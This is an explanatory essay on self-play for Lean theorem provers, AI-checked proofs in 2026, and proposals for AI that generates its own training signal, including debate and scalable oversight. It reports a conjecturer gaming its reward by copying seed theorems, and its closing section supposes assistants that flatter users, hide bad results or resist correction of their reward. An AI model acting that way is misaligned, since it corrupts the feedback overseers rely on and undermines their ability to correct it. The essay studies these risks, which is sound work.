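Unlike a set of program tests, a mathematical proof covers every possible case, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers have trained language models to create their own practice by inventing theorems in Lean and then proving them. Lean ensures that the proofs are correct, but not that the theorems are worth proving.

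### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean has premises and a conclusion. For example, if two whole numbers are odd (the premise), their sum is even (the conclusion). The proof is a piece of code. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails this check.

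Mathematics in Lean therefore resembles a closed game in its scoring. Exact scoring also protects a model that trains on its own problems. R-Zero's solver could repeatedly give the same answer to a meaningless question, but no solver can prove a false statement in Lean, so false statements earn no reward.

The rules of chess also gave AlphaZero a goal, which was to win. Lean sets no goal for a theorem prover, so something outside Lean has to decide what to study. Otherwise, the prover could spend all its time on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7. It could also practice on theorems with contradictory conditions, a flaw that spoiled many of R-Zero's questions. Such theorems are easy to prove in Lean because anything follows from a contradiction.

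### A solver, a conjecturer and a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 3,323 theorems to prove. The theorems were automatic translations into Lean, mostly of existing problems from primary school to undergraduate level. A bad translation can turn a sound problem into a false theorem, so the researchers used other language models to remove theorems that looked impossible to prove. They also removed easy ones.

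Their method adds a third role to the proposer and solver loop, and calls the proposer a conjecturer. All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that had already trained on Lean proofs:

- The conjecturer sees a target that the solver has not yet proved, and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it.
- The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean marks them. It learns from its correct proofs of theorems that it solves no more than half the time.
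- The guide rates the quality of each new theorem. It does not learn during self-play.

If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − *s*) × quality.

The first factor is the same difficulty reward as in Absolute Zero, except that it also drops to zero for the easiest 30% of theorems in the round. The quality score is the sum of up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary premises. A very complicated conclusion reduces the whole score to zero.

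For example, suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 points for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for its premises. The theorem's difficulty is 0.75, so the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A theorem that the solver proves only once has a higher difficulty, 0.875, but it gets no reward if its conclusion is a messy combination of unrelated alternatives.

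The method is less self-guided than its name suggests, because the guide's standards came largely from people. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced and changed the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

### What 200 rounds achieved

After 200 rounds, the model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. It had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, proved in four attempts at each. This shows how much long practice on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover.

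Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimated that self-play would level off at 67.1% of the targets, about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play passed the estimated ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. That figure overstates self-play's advantage, because self-play generated twice as many proofs in this comparison. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning might also have solved some of these targets.

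Most of the gain came from showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets. With neither the targets nor the guide, it wrote many suitably difficult theorems, but practising on them was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With the targets but no guide, the estimated ceiling was 65.5%, 1.6 points below the full method. This difference is small, since estimates from random halves of the data varied by about 1.1 points, but the full method was ahead throughout the run.

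The guide had a much larger effect on the theorems themselves. Without it, over 80% of the invented theorems eventually had disjunctive conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with less than 10% of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so much of the difficulty was probably in finding the right one. The unguided conjecturer gave the solver far more theorems it could learn from, yet the solver proved fewer targets.

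In one example, the target concerned side lengths. The guided conjecturer wrote a related theorem that assumed the lengths were in a particular order, as a case-by-case proof of the target would need to do. The unguided conjecturer wrote a convoluted series of alternatives.

A fixed conjecturer, which never learned, also avoided this collapse. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than either trained conjecturer because the solver soon mastered the kind of theorem the fixed one wrote. According to Bailey and colleagues, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write practice problems while it works on a hard problem.

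The solver can also stall the loop. When it was trained with CISPO, another reinforcement learning rule, its attempts at a given theorem became so alike that they usually all succeeded or all failed. The conjecturer earned nothing in either case and stopped learning. The estimated ceiling was then essentially the same as when training without any invented theorems.

### When the conjecturer copies

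*CompassPlay* tests its gradient reward on the same 3,323 targets, with the same starting model. In this experiment, the conjecturer received a seed theorem that the solver had already proved. The conjecturer got a higher reward when the gradient from the new theorem's proof pointed in the same direction as the gradient from the seed's proof.

The simplest way to match the seed's gradient is to repeat the seed. By round 75, 96% of the theorems of suitable difficulty were near copies of their seeds. At round 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing. Lean accepts such copies because renaming a variable doesn't affect a theorem's validity. The proposer in the coding experiment could not copy the reference problems because it never saw them.

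The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the overlap in wording between the two theorems, calculated as the number of distinct words and symbols they share divided by the number that appear in either. A near copy with an alignment of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. A different theorem with an alignment of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With this change, near copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible theorems from round 60 onwards.

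The table compares each version with a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty. The last column is an average over rounds 15 to 115.

| Conjecturer's reward | Near copies at round 115 | Extra targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone was worse than difficulty alone, since a theorem can be new without being useful. After 150 rounds, the solver had solved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But each method had only one run, and the 21-target difference is about 1%. Even the version that produced mostly copies was slightly ahead of the difficulty reward, so copying did little visible harm here, perhaps because the solver was also practising on the targets.

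### Conditions for continued growth

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) worked out conditions under which a prover can keep learning new theorems without limit. They model theorems as points in a network, where two theorems are linked only if every prover of the kind in training is about as likely to prove one as the other. In each round, the conjecturer picks random neighbours of theorems with known proofs, the prover attempts them, and its successes become the next training set.

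Chen and Li's result needs five conditions:

1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training works. After practising on a set of theorems, the prover has at least a probability *p* of proving each theorem of that kind, except for a small share *e*.
3. Difficulty changes gradually. The chances of proving two linked theorems differ by at most *p*/2. A prover that succeeds with probability *p* on one theorem therefore succeeds at least half as often on its neighbours, and can find their proofs by trying repeatedly.
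4. The conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, the number of links leading out is at least a fixed share, 1/κ, of all the links counted from its members.

If *e* is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems that the prover can prove after *t* rounds grows, with high probability, at least in proportion to

[(1 − *e*) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ.

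For example, in an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours, at least half of the links counted from any finite set lead out of it, so κ is 2. The training error *e* must then be below 12.5%. At 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% a round, or fivefold in ten rounds. A chain fails the fifth condition because 100 consecutive theorems have only two links leading out, so the prover can gain at most two theorems a round.

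In Chen and Li's theory, progress continues indefinitely even though the conjecturer never learns. A fixed conjecturer ran out of useful theorems in Bailey's experiment, but it kept returning to the same list of targets, whereas Chen and Li's starts each round from the newest theorems.

Exponential growth in a prover's collection can be worthless, because the prover could be adding only longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. This count is higher when the theorems it can prove are spread over several areas than when the same number come from one.

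To increase it, they designed a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the network. Suppose theorems form clusters of 100, with every theorem linked to all the others in its cluster and to three in other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster 3% of the time, while a step by the improved conjecturer does so about 75% of the time. The proof covers only a special family of networks, and it is unknown whether real theorems and language models meet the five conditions. The third is especially demanding, since a small change to a theorem can make it much harder to prove.

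### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, with proofs checked in Lean. In September an internal OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) accompanies a written proof and a Lean version. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers.

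Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The community checked whether the formal statement matched the hypothesis, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean's core. These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true, but they do mean that Lean can check proofs that nobody yet understands.

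People still chose what to prove. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's commentary *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a list mathematicians drew up in 2000, and a few other important questions. The Riemann proof took months of work with Claude under expert guidance.

Lean also checks only what someone has translated into it. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted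 the proof for one such space, while the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

Much less is public about how these systems were able to find the proofs. With its October release of several hundred results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation used, and figures on how many problems the model had attempted. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not describe the model's training.

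Even the role of human data is unclear. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes, had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), the company said that its researchers and agents had not accessed the private data. It could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models, but there is no evidence that the drafts were used to train the model that found the proof.

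No public account appears to credit self-play with any of these proofs. The systems may have practised on theorems they invented, but they may also have learned from human-written problems or relied mainly on long searches after training. The direct evidence for self-play in Lean comes from much easier mathematics, such as the school and undergraduate problems that Bailey and colleagues used.

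## Proposals for AI that generates its own training signal

The proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but most subjects have no comparable tool. Some researchers still hope that AI systems will generate most of their own training in nearly every subject, and so go beyond what people already know. These systems would need a training signal, which is any score or correction that determines what behaviour training strengthens. Researchers disagree about where that signal should come from.

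### From self-play to the "era of experience"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early case for self-play in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that self-play gets "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. An opponent of equal ability also provides the right level of challenge, however capable the players become. He concluded that agents in such a contest would have to keep becoming more intelligent, without limit.

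In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Sutskever suggested that self-play might help train systems that hold conversations. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out in the same article that all the successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach an arm basic physics, she said, but it misses the details of how surfaces touch, so learning to screw on a bottle cap takes practice in the real world.

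In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept that game-playing agents never advanced from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose that agents learn mainly from long streams of their own experience in the world. They cite AlphaProof as a system already moving this way, since it began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

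The rewards in this plan measure the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. People can still supply these rewards. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while a reward based on an expert's prediction from the recipe is only as reliable as the expert.

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion in April 2026. It had no product in June, when *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its deal for computing power. Three of the six "cofounders" it later hired had worked with Silver on AlphaStar (Kahn,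 *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, 2026).

The company's method is stricter about excluding human data than the one in the essay. Sequoia Capital, one of its lead investors, describes it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "no pre-training, no human data", whereas AlphaProof started from human proofs. AlphaStar also casts some doubt on this approach, because it played very badly in short experiments without human games.

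### Where a signal can come from

These proposals rely on different kinds of signal, and each kind can go wrong in its own way:

| Source | Example | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | a patient's resting heart rate | what happened | the measurement may leave out what people care about |
| A verifier | Lean or a code interpreter | whether an answer meets a formal test | the test may be trivial or badly written |
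| Other agents | an opponent or a negotiating partner | who did better, or whether they agreed | the agents may share a blind spot or a private convention |
| The model's own judgement | a majority vote among its answers | whether the answers agree | the answers may all be wrong |

Self-play in Go combines two of these sources. The opponent determines how hard it is to win, and the rules determine who won. Sutskever's argument concerns the opponent. Two copies of a language model could debate the causes of a war and be evenly matched, but the debate would not show which was right. Models rewarded only for agreement among their own answers have ended up giving the same stock answer to every question.

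### What computation can and cannot find

The rules of Go determine the result of perfect play from every position. Nobody knows most of these results, but finding them requires only computation. The definition of π determines its millionth digit in the same way.

Noam Brown gave Latent Space the example of a person's date of birth, which a model can't work out by thinking longer. Without web access, a model that doesn't already know the date can only make an educated guess.

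Information theory makes the difference precise. Let *F* be the fact in question and *D* everything the system starts with, including its data and any rules. Let *S* be everything it then produces by itself, using random choices that have nothing to do with *F*. The data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*F*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *D*).

Here *I*(*F*; *D*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *D* reduces the uncertainty about *F*. Suppose the data show only that somebody was born in 1970, and every day of that year is equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about the date is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. However long copies of the model discussed the date, their best guess would still have a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The birth certificate would supply all 8.5 bits.

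The rules of Go leave no uncertainty of this kind, because each position has only one correct value. The inequality ignores how much computation is needed, so a program can become superhuman from a page of rules without violating it. For the same reason, the inequality doesn't guarantee that a program will find everything the rules imply. KataGo, for example, lost to the cyclic attack even though it had all the information it needed to defend against it.

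Many of the facts that self-play failed to supply are about people. The rules of Diplomacy don't specify what a human ally will expect, and those of the lever game don't specify which lever a stranger will choose. But a small amount of human data can sometimes supply such facts. Half an hour of recorded human driving was enough to make a self-taught driving policy cause far fewer collisions.

The two kinds of question are not always clearly distinct. If scientists know the relevant laws well enough, a simulator can turn a question about nature into a computation. Quanta Magazine uses protein folding as an example, because chemists know the rules roughly well enough to work out particular cases but can't search all the possible shapes.

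Data can also imply facts that nobody has noticed. For example, one document may mention that a woman turned 30 on the day a bridge opened, and another may give the opening date. A model that combines them can work out her date of birth without any new information. A large language model is trained on so much text that the limit set by the inequality may be far above what the model can currently produce.

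### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples generated by a program rather than collected from the world. Silver and Sutton had already argued that any fixed procedure for generating them would soon fall behind an improving agent. Sutton now goes further in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode in which he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from experience.

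The big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must continually update its approximations. If this is right, every simulator leaves something out, and an agent can't discover what is missing by practicing inside the simulator.

Earlier robot experiments partly support this objection. Sony had to correct its table-tennis simulator with data from real matches. But GIGAFLOW's driving policy and DeepMind's soccer robots transferred successfully from simulators much simpler than their test environments. Both relied on domain randomisation, which works when people know roughly what the simulator is likely to get wrong. The objection is therefore strongest against a system meant to learn about everything from generated data, and weaker against one that practises a single well-understood task.

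### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asked how much a system could improve with no outside contact at all. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside it. The observer judges the agent's performance but can't send anything in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute score inside the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability if the system meets three conditions:

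- **Feedback.** The internal score must be informative and must continue to match the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage.** The agent must keep generating experience across the whole range of situations that the observer cares about.
- **Scale.** The system must have enough computing power and memory.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats the third condition as a temporary obstacle. The first condition, good feedback, is harder to meet because reinforcement learning uses the score to correct behaviour and has no way to correct the score itself. Good feedback also doesn't ensure coverage, since even a perfect judge can't reward an idea that the agent never tries. KataGo, for example, had a perfect scoring signal but poor coverage. Coverage can also fail in Lean, where a system that invented practice theorems drifted into convoluted ones when no guide rated their quality.

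Schaul illustrates the idea with a hypothetical closed system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It contains an agent, Lean and a list of theorems, and the agent earns a point for each new proof. The agent also invents smaller theorems and stores them for later use, until they lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

In Schaul's view, no method of training language models in 2024 met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word of real text ties a model to outside data, but it poorly matches what users want and gives no guidance beyond the existing text. Human ratings match what people want, but a system that needs them isn't closed. A second model trained to imitate the ratings would close the system, but the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

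His solution is to use many narrow "language games", such as negotiation or role-play, each with its own rules and score. A "meta-critic" then has to judge only which games are worth playing, and it can do so after the agent has played them for a while. This is easier than grading every sentence in an open conversation. But the meta-critic's judgements are also feedback, so they too have to keep matching what the observer wants.

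Schaul argues that such a system could go vastly beyond its initial knowledge. This is consistent with the information argument if the system gains only better skills or conclusions that follow from what it already has. But a system that closed a year ago can't meet the feedback condition if the observer asks who won last week's election, because nothing inside it distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

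### Debate as a zero-sum game

Schaul lists debate as an example of a language game. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people can't easily check. Debate would give these questions the structure that makes self-play work in Go, with two players whose interests are exactly opposed.

Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which copy gave more true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

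For example, suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 500-page inspection report found a dam to be safe. One says it did. The other quotes a passage on page 312 that describes a crack. The first now has to explain that passage, and the judge can settle the matter by reading one page.

A debate can also show things that a single adviser can't. No short list of moves proves that a chess position is a win for White, because Black may reply differently at every turn. But if two perfect players play it out, the judge only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues used this comparison to show that, in theory, perfect debaters let a judge with limited time decide far harder questions than the judge could by checking one debater's proof.

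They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the pixels.

The minimax theorem applies to debate, but only to winning the judge's vote. Self-play may therefore produce debaters that no opponent can beat in front of a particular judge, but they will be honest only if honesty wins that judge's vote.

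Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle in 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only guess where the mistake is. If the judge examines one step at random, it will look sound 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will usually win.

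In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed different rules for debate. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to identify the false one. In the example with 100 steps, the second debater could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the long argument no longer looks convincing. The first debater can challenge a probability, and the debate then moves to that smaller claim.

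Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the main answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change it much. Arguments that depend entirely on one fragile step don't meet this requirement.

Experiments with language models have been encouraging on simpler questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested debate on questions about long passages of text. The judge, another language model, answered more accurately after self-play had made the debaters better at winning. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. Self-play therefore improved something outside the game's own score. But the debaters could quote from the text, which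 makes lies easier to expose than in a long scientific argument.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after a discussion with one. Engels and colleagues were less hopeful in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studied weaker models supervising stronger ones. For a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, and less often with a larger gap. At the same 400-point gap, their estimates for the other three games were below 14%.

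### The case for optimism

The information argument applies most strongly to a system that starts with no human knowledge. A pretrained language model starts with a huge amount of it, including many of the conventions that self-taught Hanabi and Diplomacy agents lacked. Brown told Latent Space that this starting point is essential for learning to reason. He said that training GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to think for longer would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. On this view, self-generated training mainly has to teach a model to make better use of what it already knows. Ineffable has chosen to start without this human knowledge.

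Developers can also build many training environments. A policy trained only through self-play in a vast range of generated kitchens learned to cooperate with people in kitchens it had never seen. Schaul's collection of language games applies a similar idea to language. However, each new environment still needs a score that people have reason to trust, and a reliable way to judge advice is much harder to create than another kitchen.

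Brown's third argument concerns Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. No simple program can judge the quality of these reports, yet he considers the tool extremely successful and calls it an "existence proof" that reasoning models can do well without easily checked rewards. It is good evidence that reasoning training helps with more than mathematics and code. It is much weaker evidence that a model could evaluate its own work, because Deep Research takes in new information from the web, and people can recognise a useful report even when no program can score it.

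### A rising score and a drifting aim

A training signal that no longer reflects the truth tends to produce a useless model. A signal that still measures something real, but not what people intended, is a greater safety concern. Training can then make a system increasingly capable at the wrong task, and its developers may take the rising score as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a mild example of how pursuing a measurable goal can harm people. It was meant to engage users, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that it learned racist insults were the best way to do so. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded rewards includes likes, profit and power, which are all easy to measure and to increase in harmful ways.

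Silver and Sutton suggest using a separate network to turn a user's request into a reward, rather than blindly maximising one such quantity. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction serves as a higher-level goal, and the network adjusts the reward when the user is unhappy. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage, but acknowledge that perfect alignment with what people want isn't guaranteed.

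This works as long as people notice the problem and can still reverse it. If a fitness assistant raised the step count by persuading its user to strap the tracker to a dog, someone would soon notice. But an assistant that raised the user's satisfaction through flattery, or by hiding bad results, would corrupt the feedback meant to correct it. A system that plans far ahead might also try to prevent a correction, because a changed reward would interfere with its current goal.

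Silver and Sutton recognise some of these risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow progress. But this applies only to learning that depends on the physical world. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, and a system that generates its own tasks inside a computer could change just as quickly, leaving people little time to notice that its aim has drifted.

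Schaul expects anyone who builds a superhuman system will want to keep checking it from outside instead of trusting that its goals have stayed the same. He also thinks it may be much easier to detect bad behaviour afterwards than to design games that prevent it. In mathematics, a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when a model trained on its own majority votes began to get worse. Developers have to keep such a test out of training, or the model may learn to pass it without improving at anything else. They also need someone who knows the right answers, which becomes harder to arrange as systems move on to questions no person can answer.
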